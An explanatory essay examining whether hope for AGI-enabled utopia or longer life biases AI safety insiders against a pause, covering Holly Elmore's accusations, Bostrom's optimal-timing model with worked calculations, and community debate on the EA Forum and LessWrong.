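# Does hope for AGI-enabled utopia or immortality bias AI safety insiders against a pause?

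## What pause advocates accuse AI safety insiders of

In debates over artificial intelligence, a pause is a halt to developing systems more capable than today's best. Proposals differ over who would stop and for how long. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop for six months. Campaigners now mostly ask for an international treaty with no fixed end date. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and about superintelligence, which would be far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such systems would stay under human control.

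Some of the people who have warned longest about the dangers of AI lead the campaign for a pause, but many others work at AI companies, fund or do technical research, or oppose the pauses that have been proposed. Some pause advocates say this is because insiders want the transformed world that AGI might bring and hope to live in it. Some insiders deny having this hope, some acknowledge it as one value among others, and some say they object to particular pauses on strategic grounds.

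The most prominent accuser is Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training who left the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2023 to campaign for a moratorium and then founded PauseAI US. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, she says the group seeks a treaty to pause frontier AI until there is "representative oversight" and work can continue safely. The group is small, with a staff of three and a projected yearly budget of $440,000 around the end of 2025, according to Elmore's *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. She also described it as a coalition of anyone who thinks a pause would be good, so members need not share her opinion of AI safety researchers. She calls her public criticism of individuals "pretty extracurricular" to the group's main work of connecting voters with their representatives, as quoted in *Holly Elmore*, an entry in Reletter's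 newsletter directory.

The people Elmore criticises come largely from two overlapping communities. One is effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. EA has supplied much of AI safety's staff and funding, and Elmore was an organiser in the movement for a decade. The other community, the rationalists, gathered around LessWrong, a website Eliezer Yudkowsky founded that still hosts his essays on reasoning. Both communities have roots in transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. Many transhumanists looked forward to a singularity, when AI would transform the world faster than people could follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association before his work on extinction risks made him famous, and Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute,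 now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Yudkowsky himself moved far from that starting point. Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Doom Debates* with Elmore as guest, recalled that in about 1999 Yudkowsky treated building superintelligence as the meaning of life. Yudkowsky then decided that it had to be built safely, then that only the theory of safety was within reach, and finally that nobody should build it at all. MIRI now asks for a treaty, as PauseAI US does. Others in the community still routinely plan for a transformed world. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) urges the movement to help make the transition to a post-AGI society go well, and its new causes include space governance and the welfare of AI systems.

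### Elmore's accusation

Elmore put the charge most bluntly in an EA Forum comment from about the end of 2025, writing that the AI safety part of EA "has always been this weird elitist conspiracy to ...". She was replying to someone from an EA group and arguing that local groups should have been doing grassroots work on AI, which requires no dealings with AI companies. She identified no plan or conspirators, and "conspiracy" is best read as an insult about exclusiveness.

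Elmore's claim in the *Doom Debates* interview, which came out in July 2026, is more careful, since it treats hope for a world transformed by AI as one cause among others and applies to many insiders, not all. She was explaining to Shapira why EA and rationalist circles show "bizarre resistance" to dealing with AI danger through elected governments and diplomacy. Part of the reason, she said, is that these people want the problem to stay technical, something they can handle in their own way. She also thinks that people with equity in Anthropic or OpenAI hope these companies will win, "usher in a brave new world" and perhaps bring about the singularity. "At some level," she added, "I think that's operative for many core people."

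Together, her statements form a causal chain. An insider hopes for what AGI would bring and so comes to want a part in bringing it about. That desire leads the insider to judge arguments for continuing more leniently than arguments for stopping, which is motivated reasoning, and therefore to resist a pause.

Elmore has made each part of this argument at one time or another. On the hope for utopia, she wrote in June 2025 in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a running thread on the EA Forum, that the rationalists "wanted the Singularity and to imagine colonizing Galaxies more than to protect people". On the wish to take part, she told Shapira that she imagines an AI company employee weighing resignation, which would mean getting none of the rewards, against staying for a chance at being "a trillionaire in the singularity". She also objected to people who hedge between a pause and a good outcome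 under the companies. She said they console themselves that they will be fine if things go one way, and that this keeps them from trying to control the future in the ways still open.

The charge of bias assumes that insiders' desires shape their beliefs, and Elmore supports it with observations from inside the community. She wrote that people who set out to change the industry from within "are quickly captured and then rationalize together", and that their habits of discussion are so flexible that they can always find a way out. She suspects that demands for rigour serve the same purpose. She says EAs stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss the policy. That would fit motivated reasoning, but someone with sound reasons to think protests useless would also have stayed at home and mentioned the turnout afterwards.

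Her account of Yudkowsky complicates her argument. She credits him with painfully giving up his belief in "the singularity happening in a good way". By her account, then, a person can hold the hope deeply and still be persuaded to support a treaty. The hope would then be a pressure that some people resist, and we would need to know how many do not.

The singularity is one of several motives Elmore names, and not the one she names most. In April 2025, in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, she told employees of the companies to quit, hard as it would be to lose the pay, the prestige and "the hope that they would fix the problem". That hope is for safety, which is nearly the opposite of a hope for paradise. In her parting message to the movement, *“Influence from within” on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*, she refers to people on the industry's "money and glory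 payroll". In the interview, she attributed the sympathies of Dean Ball, a policy writer who had just joined OpenAI, to friendships with people around Anthropic. She claimed that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the funder now called Coefficient Giving for Anthropic, found the chance to help make its model Claude "just too exciting" to pass up. And she thought LessWrong readers were unenthusiastic about Yudkowsky's 2025 book because they wanted the technical material they had come for.

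Elmore sometimes describes the appeal of the singularity as a matter of status. In the June 2025 thread, she described influential EAs as "terrified of not having the vision to go for the Singularity" and of looking like Luddites. Someone could have that fear without wanting the singularity, because they want the respect of people who do.

In these statements, Elmore refers to "the Singularity", "AI benefits" and "a brave new world", but does not mention immortality or longer lives. Transhumanists have long expected a singularity to defeat ageing, so a reader could easily infer the connection, but the charge that insiders resist a pause because they hope to live for centuries goes beyond what she said.

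In *You can just leave EA*, Elmore distinguishes a core community, which controls the money and sets the trends, from ordinary members, whom she invites to drop the label. David Denkenberger replied in the June 2025 thread that it was more accurate to say a minority of EAs are accelerationists but the community as a whole is not. A commenter under her farewell post cited a forum poll in which only 5% wanted to accelerate AI, while 39% wanted AGI never built or AI paused now in some form. Elmore answers that members outside the core may well agree with her, but "they aren't the influential ones". Her reply is partly fair, since a poll of forum users cannot show what a few dozen funders and researchers think, but it leaves her claim resting on her own acquaintance with that core.

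### What "bias" can mean

Before she spoke of the singularity in this way, Elmore (2023) wrote in a funding application on the charity platform Manifund that people in AI safety were "biased against political advocacy". There, "biased" meant a distaste for a method. Saying that a hope biases people combines three claims that need different evidence.

Suppose a researcher hopes that AGI will end disease and poverty, and this hope leads them to put the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty when the evidence supports one in five. This kind of error of fact is distortion. One could look for it by comparing the estimates of people who share the hope with those of equally informed people who don't, or by checking whether the researcher scrutinises bad news more closely than good news.

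Suppose instead that the same researcher accepts the figure of one in five and says openly that the prize is worth the risk. Then there is no error to find. People who think the gamble monstrous, or deny that a small group may take it on everyone's behalf, are disputing values and authority. Elmore's most serious complaint is of this kind. She told Shapira that the whole project amounts to "a coup of everyone on Earth", and whether that is true doesn't depend on how accurate Anthropic's probability estimates are. She also reports that insiders say openly that they want the benefits. When she tells EAs that working from within is unrealistic, they answer that the greatest outcome would be to influence the companies from inside and also get "AI benefits". People who tell her this are not hiding a motive, though they may still have misjudged the odds.

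Or the researcher may own shares in an AI company. This is a conflict of interest, and anyone who knows about the shares can identify it without knowing what the researcher believes. The conflict is a reason to disclose the shares and to discount the researcher's advice on a pause, but it does not show that the advice is wrong or insincere.

Elmore makes all of these claims, and they sometimes conflict. In the subtitle of "On callouts pt 2", a June 2026 post on her newsletter, she states that everyone she has called out made "a conscious deal with the devil". A conscious deal is not a bias in the first sense, because someone who makes one sees the danger clearly and takes the reward anyway. A motive that works "at some level", by contrast, may be hidden from the person who has it. Both accounts could be true of different people, but they could hardly both be true of the same person about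 the same decision.

### Other versions of the charge

A list of arguments that circulated on the EA Forum, written to persuade a technical researcher that stopping AGI is hard but doable, traces the bias to the field's history. It notes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky each started a techno-utopian organisation first, and infers that they brought along the assumptions that technological progress is inevitable, that more advanced technology is good, and that people can control its hazards. On this account, newcomers who found these ideas congenial joined and absorbed them more deeply over time, and the belief in inevitability gave everyone an excuse to work on interesting technical puzzles. Unlike Elmore's chain, this explanation relies on selection and habit, so it doesn't require anyone to crave paradise, only a community that never thought hard about stopping because its founders hadn't.

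Mollie Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, goes much further. She calls EA "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that its leaders and funders use it to try to make transhumanism look like the natural extension of global aid. She treats the turn to safety and extinction risk as part of that strategy. This is a claim about intent, and shared ancestry is not enough to prove it. Critics of AI culture use a broader label, "TESCREAL", an acronym that groups transhumanism and singularitarianism with EA and longtermism, the view that the welfare of the many people who may live in the far future is a leading moral concern. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* points out that the label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history. If both belong to the same intellectual tradition,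 belonging to it predicts little about a person's view of a pause.

In 2025 Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, divided the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A believes that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and that its own company or country should build it first. Camp B believes that nobody should race to build it. Tegmark noted that people from both camps had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but that no head of a leading American AI company would sign the 2025 statement against superintelligence, although he had asked them all. He did not attribute anyone's position to hope of utopia, though he is sometimes read as doing so. He warned that predicting a person's camp from corporate funding would be too simple, and the only motive he reported was the fear of a top company's employee that signing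 the 2025 statement would hurt his career. An EA Forum user who reposted the text blamed the stance of the movement's powerful members on investments in Anthropic or plain techno-utopian wishfulness.

Other sympathisers tend not to mention the singularity. On the same forum, Pause AI / Veganish, a supporter of the campaign, wrote that profit and the idea of a "good guy with an ASI company" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) may have corroded the community's sense of right and wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, endorsed the gist of what Elmore had said about courage in June 2025, and said that he had struggled with it himself while at the company. He listed peer pressure, money and status as forces that he thought affect even people who believe themselves immune.

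### The dispute over inferring motives

Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, is a friendly critic of Elmore. He thinks many of her attacks contain a point nobody else dares to make, but he objects to her guessing at people's motives. When she said that Ball had really wanted to work at Anthropic, he replied that she did not know that. He argued that people's motives are often unclear even to themselves, and that very different minds can produce the same conduct. Elmore thought one man privately lacked confidence, but in Shapira's view an extremely overconfident man might behave the same way. Shapira would expect at least one or two of every ten such guesses to be right, and some to be wrong. He also argued that people who resent the guesses stop listening to the moral argument that joining an AI company may contribute to a disaster, whatever the reason for joining.

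Elmore rejected the rule. She said the benefit of the doubt "is what the AI industry depends on". She argued that people and companies misrepresent their intentions and nobody will admit to acting for status or excitement, so a norm against inferring motives that people would deny lets everyone hide theirs. She calls this "toxic charity". She also said that if she approaches an Anthropic employee with a humble question, she gets a polished account of ten years' thought about AI safety, while an accusation might make the person examine their own motives.

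Shapira's argument shows that the same conduct can fit different motives, so a confident claim about a particular person's motive usually goes beyond the evidence. Elmore is right that motives are still relevant and open to discussion, as they are in courts and ethics boards, and that a community that treats the subject as bad manners will be slow to notice when its interests have shifted its opinions. But her argument only justifies raising a motive as a possibility. It doesn't make any given guess more likely to be correct, and she conceded this about Ball when she said that only he would know whether she was right.

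Her way of checking her guesses is even weaker. When Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took her criticism hard, she supposed it hurt "because there's some truth to it", but false accusations hurt too. If denial is a sign of concealment and distress is a sign of guilt, no response could count in the accused person's favour.

Shapira then offered himself as a test case. He is enthusiastic about Anthropic's coding tool and owns AI stocks, which he expects to profit from before things go wrong, yet he supports a pause. He asked Elmore why she had not called him out. She answered that investing in AI is "playing with fire" and morally corrupting, and conceded that she might be lenient with him because they have known each other a long time. One person's case proves little, but Shapira has the excitement and the financial stake without the resistance to a pause that they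 are supposed to produce.

A commenter under Elmore's April 2025 post restated her charge in a way that avoids most of this quarrel. The commenter took no position on whether anyone should work for the companies, but offered the hypothesis that people in general systematically underestimate how much money, power and prestige will sway their judgement, and asked how anyone who takes such a job anyway could guard against the effect. Hope for a transformed world could be added to that list of influences, and evidence could then count for or against its effect without anyone having to guess a colleague's motives.

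## How hope for a longer life or a better world bears on when to build AGI

Elmore assumes that people who hope to live in the world AGI might bring have a reason to resist a pause, which isn't obvious. If superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will live in that world, so someone who badly wants to see it might also be the most willing to wait.

Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest attempt to work out this trade-off, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing AGI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence (one that does what its makers intend) might cure disease and reverse ageing. The paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people alive now. In the LessWrong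 version, he says he had planned a companion analysis for people who mainly want to minimise extinction risk, but that he might never write it. He also warns that the best date, all things considered, depends on factors the paper leaves out.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which exceeds 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. At a risk of 97%, the expected remaining life is 42 years, nearly all of it from the 3% chance of living for centuries. If superintelligence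 added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would drop to 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so a launch can pass that test and still be much worse than waiting. Suppose the risk is 95% and safety research cuts it by a tenth of its current level each year. Launching at once gives an expected 70 years of life, compared with 40 if AGI is never launched. But the best wait in Bostrom's model is 15.5 years, which by his formula raises the expected total to nearly 790 years. By then the risk would be under 19%, and about two-thirds of the people alive today would still be alive to benefit.

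The rest of the paper is about when to launch AGI. Bostrom sets the yearly chance of dying before launch at 2.5%, to match the 40 years, and lets safety research reduce the risk of catastrophe at various speeds. He then adds a 3% discount rate, which makes distant years count for less. Next he also assumes that life after AGI is twice as good as life now, and finally that each extra year matters less to someone who already has many. The table gives the best waiting time in each version when each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

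| Version of Bostrom's model | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| With 3% discounting | launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| And life twice as good after AGI | launch at once | launch at once | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| And diminishing value of extra years | launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

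The best time to launch depends heavily on how fast safety improves. If it doesn't improve at all, people die during the wait and the risk stays the same, so in the basic model it is best to launch at once, even at a risk of 95%. If safety improves very fast, a wait of a year or two is enough. The longest waits are best when safety improves at a rate between these extremes.

Bostrom also thinks progress on safety would be fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers could test the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. If people could choose the date, their best choice under his model would be to build AGI immediately and then wait 1.3 years before deploying it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". So a person who wants a longer life and accepts Bostrom's assumptions would often favour a short pause at the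 end of development, but would oppose the open-ended treaty that PauseAI US wants now.

### A simplified calculation

Two quantities are enough to show why the same hope can point either way. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe at launch and *m* a person's yearly chance of dying before it. Someone who cares only about living to see a good outcome wants to make one number as large as possible: the chance of surviving until launch, multiplied by (1 − *p*). Each year of waiting shrinks the first factor by *m* and raises the second in proportion to the fall in *p*. Waiting therefore pays as long as

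(yearly fall in *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*) > *m*.

Suppose *p*, the chance that AGI turns out badly, starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting one year then raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. A person with a 3% yearly chance of dying (*m*) should want to launch now, because waiting lowers their chance of living to see a good outcome. If they had to wait eight years, that chance would fall from 80% to about 72%. A person with a 1% yearly chance of dying should wait about eight years, until *p* is just under 9%, which raises their chance from 80% to 84%. When *m* is close to zero, waiting improves a person's chance for as long as *p* keeps falling.

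Bostrom's own formula gives similar results. It gives a wait of 8.6 years when *m* is 1% and no wait when *m* is 3%. At his population average of 2.5%, he gets 8.1 months and the simplified rule gives about five. His waits are slightly longer because his model also counts the years people live before launch as a benefit.

For a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, *m* is about 0.07%, so the rule gives a wait of 32 years. Mortality rises with age, so the correct wait is shorter, but still well over a decade. Bostrom similarly concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should want AGI sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. A healthy, well-paid researcher of 30 who accepts these numbers and hopes to live for centuries therefore has a selfish reason to support a long pause.

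That researcher may still want to hurry for the sake of others, such as ageing parents or the many people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date for building AGI earlier. Elmore imagines an AI company employee who hopes to become a trillionaire in the singularity. That employee could lose the fortune if a rival built AGI first, and so has a reason to hurry that a young person who only wants to live longer does not have. Bostrom acknowledges that some people may want AGI sooner for glory, profit or influence, but he leaves these motives out of his calculations.

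The starting risk matters too. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. If *p* starts there and shrinks at the same rate, even the person with a 3% yearly chance of dying should wait nearly eight years. But if *p* starts at 20% and shrinks by only 1% of its value each year, the person with a 1% yearly chance of dying should launch at once. Two people who want a long life equally can therefore disagree about a pause because one expects it to reduce the risk more than the other does.

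The example assumes that *p* is known and falls steadily, but a pause might slow safety research that depends on the newest systems. It also assumes that somebody controls the launch date and that no rival will launch first. It leaves out how good life is before and after AGI, a person's children, and anyone not yet born.

### Whether people want what the model promises

"Utopia" can mean riches or long life, and economists have found that the two justify very different levels of extinction risk. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, published a model in 2024 in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, the answer depends heavily on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If AI also lowers mortality, the planner will accept a much greater total risk. Jones's earlier work with Robert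 Hall helps explain why. As people get richer, each further increase in spending matters less to them, while another year of life keeps its value. On this reasoning, people who already live well have a fairly weak reason to gamble on AI for a richer world but a strong one to gamble on it for a much longer life.

The case for hurrying is therefore open to the objection that AGI may not be the only way to live longer. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatment from ordinary medicine, or from more limited AI, could push the best launch date back considerably. He writes that if people merely became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, because most people alive now could expect to live to see it.

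He also calculates how a sudden fall in mortality would change the best pause. If AGI is ready today with a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 when ordinary mortality has already dropped to the level he expects after AGI. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it grows to about 15 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. He models the pace of safety research in several stages, but in his main tables he assumes that nothing except AGI will change how long people live. This is a serious gap, because a society that wanted long life and feared AI could fund research on ageing during a pause.

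Many people may not want the transhumanist future. Religious and secular traditions warn against pursuing immortality, and some people would find a world remade by superintelligence almost as unwelcome as the end of this one. Bostrom discusses a milder view he calls the "full cup", that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. He grants that anyone who holds this view should want AGI significantly later. But he thinks the view is mistaken, because people who say they have had enough life are picturing extra years of frailty and loneliness, whereas AGI might restore their youth and keep their friends alive too. He may be right about what people would want if they believed in that offer. However, a model that gives everyone a large gain from 1,400 years of life assumes that everyone would accept it, and it doesn't address who has the right to take the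 risk on behalf of those who would refuse.

A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that ordinary people also care about their children's happiness and about the world not ending. The commenter expected people to quote the paper loosely as support for acceleration, although the calculation sets aside most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as correct or as his all-things-considered view. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and so worth examining separately. The paper says its analysis does not imply support for any particular policy.

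### When future generations count

Bostrom is better known for an argument that points the other way. In 2003, he was already considering whether to speed up or slow down superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and he argued in "Astronomical Waste" that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely, because extinction would destroy so much. Suppose a good future would last a billion years and every year counts equally. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point then gains ten million years of that future in expectation, far more than the few decades lost to a delay.

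The rule from the simplified calculation still applies, but *m* now stands for the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1%, and *p* again starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth of itself each year, the best wait is 29 years, by which time *p* is below 1%. An earlier model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), balances the same two dangers. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. The yearly danger of waiting is much higher for a selfish actor than for humanity because it includes the actor's own death from any cause.

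Concern for the far future can sometimes favour building AGI sooner. Bostrom expects the background risk of catastrophe to rise as other dangerous technologies appear, and a high enough risk would make waiting dangerous for humanity as well. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper that faster economic growth could shorten the period in which the world can build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. A longtermist who wants to hurry needs an argument of this kind, because the deaths of people now alive, which drive the result in Bostrom's 2026 paper, make almost no difference to the longtermist calculation.

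### The fear that a pause would never end

A permanent pause would lose everything superintelligence might bring, no matter whose future counts. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on LessWrong on 30 November, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. According to wolajacy, AI progress depends on Moore's law, the long-run fall in the cost of computing, and on a huge rise in investment that has its own momentum. Investors scare easily, so a pause would probably cause a collapse in funding, known as an AI winter, and restarting would be hard.

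Even if this is right, computing would keep getting cheaper, so the argument better supports predicting a long delay than a permanent one. For a 40-year-old who hopes to live for centuries, a 70-year delay is as bad as a permanent ban, but for someone who cares about the next billion years, only the permanent ban is a disaster.

Bostrom describes another way for a pause to last forever. People might set a launch date for AGI and postpone it each time it arrived, like a swimmer who dreads cold water and keeps deciding to go in a minute later. This could happen even if everyone is consistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, they will always have a personal reason to wait a few more decades, and their successors will have the same reason when those decades are over. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single actor or an international body controlled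 the timing. He therefore considers an international prohibition, which PauseAI US and MIRI ask for, the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, since tight enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue.

Three weeks before wolajacy's post, Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time after a pause is low. She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If the technology is so valuable, she writes, "you're probably not going to forget about it". She also suspects that people who want to settle the matter now trust themselves much more than people who come later.

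Grace's reply works well against the idea that society would lose interest, but less well against Bostrom's example of the swimmer, because the swimmer hasn't forgotten the water. Hope for a longer life or a better world does support her, though. If many capable and wealthy people long for what superintelligence could give them, they will press for an end to any pause, and the old and the sick will have the strongest reasons to join them.

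wolajacy's claim that a permanent halt is worse than a moderate risk may be true, but it counts against a pause only if the pause is fairly likely to become permanent. Suppose an eight-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to under 9%, as in the simplified calculation, and that never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction. Someone who cares about the far future should still choose the pause unless the chance of its becoming permanent is above about one in eight. If a future without superintelligence is half as good as a successful future with it, the chance would have to be above one in four.

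Some pauses carry little danger of becoming permanent. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving defends a conditional or limited halt by a single company, which would move its staff to safety research and products and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a company to use its technical lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. Someone whose only objection to a pause is that it might last forever has little reason to oppose either proposal.

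## What safety insiders say about their own hopes and reasons

Matthew Barnett has said that concern for people he loves counts against a pause. He worked at Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, with funding from donors who hoped its work would help make AI safer. In a 2025 discussion on the EA Forum, he described his ethics as a mix of attachment to particular people, starting with himself, his family and his friends, and a broader utilitarian concern for well-being. These attachments "incline me away from supporting a pause on AI", he wrote, because AI might speed up medicine in time to save people who are alive now.

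Barnett doesn't favour a pause on utilitarian grounds either. If AIs replaced humanity, he argues, they might build a civilisation with just as much well-being, so people who treat human extinction as the loss of all future value are favouring their own species. He still thinks extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time, so he also considered whether a pause would be good for them. He imagined a ten-year pause that cut the risk from 2% to 1%. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during those ten years, which he thought was too many to justify the reduction in risk. This comparison favours AI because it assumes that, without the pause, AI would have prevented every one of those deaths from the first year. Barnett agrees that delay is rational for someone who thinks extinction is likely.

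Barnett's opponent in the debate, who was in their mid-twenties, also considered their own survival and favoured slowing down. They had little chance of dying naturally in the next 20 years, but said they would be "a lot more opposed" to delay if they expected to die of old age within five. Barnett replied that a 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, roughly the chance he gave of AI killing him in that time. He also asked whether they had any elderly relatives they cared about. They granted that delay had a small personal downside, but compared with Barnett, they thought AI was more dangerous and expected a pause to reduce the danger faster. Both treated a longer life as a legitimate consideration, and much of their disagreement was about the risk.

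Barnett founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. The startup builds training environments for AI agents and aims at "the full automation of the economy". In its announcement, the company looked forward to "vast abundance". Elmore called Barnett a "sellout and traitor" on X, and when he complained about this on the EA Forum, several people there replied to her. One called her tweet "pretty unreasonable". Erich Grunewald argued that Barnett could hardly have sold out, because he was acting on principles he had openly defended. Marcus Abramovitch, a Mechanize investor, wrote that PauseAI's policies and inflammatory style were not mainstream in EA.

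Others thought she had a point. Chris Leong said she had expressed what many people felt. He called the founding of Mechanize "a betrayal of sorts" that would make it harder for funders to support researchers with differing views. Michael Dickens objected that Barnett had taken safety money and was now using the results to speed up AI. Barnett denied this, saying the company had separate funding and did not plan to make meaningful use of his earlier work. Leong thought "meaningful" was too vague to settle the matter.

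People also dispute whether any of Mechanize's founders had been safety insiders. Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *You Better Mechanize*. The AI researcher Richard Ngo first criticised the founders as safety people who had switched to accelerating AI, then reported that Besiroglu denied they had belonged to the safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three, remembered them discussing safety in good faith without ever seeming to want AI slowed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Epoch had clearly presented itself as caring about safety, and someone quoted its director, Jaime Sevilla, saying that he personally took AI risks seriously. Mowshowitz agreed that Sevilla cares about safety, but thought he worried mainly about concentration of power and had substantial motivation to accelerate AI. He also noted that Mechanize's founders did not expect superintelligence until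 about 2045. That belief gives them less reason to fear automating work now, whatever they hope for.

A MIRI employee wrote about the same hope with more feeling in a LessWrong essay. The author asks, "Can you imagine dying on the eve of the singularity?" while thinking of a 90-year-old grandmother who might live to see AI restore her health, and of the grandmother's husband, who died too soon. Nectome, a company that preserves people's brains after death in the hope of later revival, paid for the essay, and the author concludes that preservation is worth arranging however AI turns out. The author also roughly shares Yudkowsky's view that the world needs to change course on AI. If preservation works, people who die during a pause could still see what comes after it, so people who expect it to work have less reason to hurry AI development.

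Some writers state the trade more bluntly. wolajacy, who argues against a pause out of fear that we would never get superintelligence, reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book to "if no one builds it, everyone dies". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, has spoken of his personal "Faust parameter", the greatest risk of existential catastrophe he would accept. Critics can dispute the values or numbers in such statements without having to uncover a hidden motive.

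### People who reject the trade or limit it

In late 2023 someone on the edge of the rationalist community published a LessWrong post about wanting AGI to arrive at "the last possible moment" that would still save the author and the people close to them. The author had never met anyone else who said this openly, and had met suspicion or hostility when raising it at meetups. This could mean that hardly anyone thinks this way, or that those who do keep quiet. The author suspected that some people were hiding the view, even from themselves, and that this might explain part of the disagreement over pausing. But the author also saw a problem with this theory, because online accelerationists mostly use pseudonyms and so have little reason to hide.

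Many commenters rejected the idea. One did not want AGI timed to their own life expectancy, and thought most decent people would die to prevent the extinction of their civilisation. Another called the view "perverse and sociopathic". But some agreed with it, including a longtime MIRI supporter who did not care about a glorious future without themselves or the people they loved. Another had discussed it with only one friend and would "quietly and strongly support efforts to that end". So at least one person was keeping such a wish private, though nothing in the comment suggests they worked in AI safety or had any say over a pause.

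People who shared the wish drew different conclusions from it. One fully shared it but still wanted AI development stopped, because they were fairly young and highly confident that near-term AGI would kill everyone. Others thought AGI was already so close that making it safer would improve their own chances of survival more than speeding it up would.

Soares's *A Case for Courage When Speaking of AI Danger* (2025) urged people to state their fears about AI without embarrassment. In the comments, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller went further and said people in the AI industry should be stigmatised as evil. A commenter called Drake, who works on making Anthropic's models more capable, objected. Drake believed this work lowered the risk of extinction on balance, but saw about a 25% chance that it was "a horrible mistake". Miller replied that tobacco kills about eight million people a year and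 superintelligence could kill eight billion. The discussion then turned to whether extinction is much worse than eight billion deaths.

Habryka argued that the answer matters a great deal for policy. He wrote that people who care nothing for future generations should prioritize immortality for the living, and that AGI is probably the best way to get it. If AGI would otherwise take more than 50 years, most people alive today would die first, so by that standard rushing would be right at any extinction risk below 50%. He added that such reasoning could lead people to slow down only when a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. If they kept accepting a 1% risk every year for the sake of speed, they would more likely than not destroy humanity within a century.

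Miller asked how any sane person could not care about future people. Habryka answered that he also found not caring unreasonable, and was only working out what followed from it. He put the chance that deploying superintelligence would kill everyone at well over 50%. He said that if he didn't care about the future, he would probably still favour some slowdown, but less forcefully, and would think some of the measures he now supports were harmful.

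Another participant noted that few people consistently ignore future generations, since anyone who cares about everybody alive in 2035 already cares about children not yet born. A third disputed Habryka's century of repeated gambles, arguing that once people had taken the risk of AI for the sake of longer lives, they would face few similar choices. This commenter added that even someone who cared only about people alive now should probably want to delay wildly superhuman AI for about ten years. During that time, controlled AIs at or slightly below the level of the best human experts could work on safety and perhaps reduce deaths from disease.

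This commenter accepted that concern for people alive today would not by itself justify the long pause MIRI discusses, but thought there was only about a 7% chance that the world would do even as much as that concern does justify. If that is right, people who disagree about how much future generations matter could still support the same measures for quite some time, and hope for immortality would not be a good reason to oppose the modest delays that seem politically possible.

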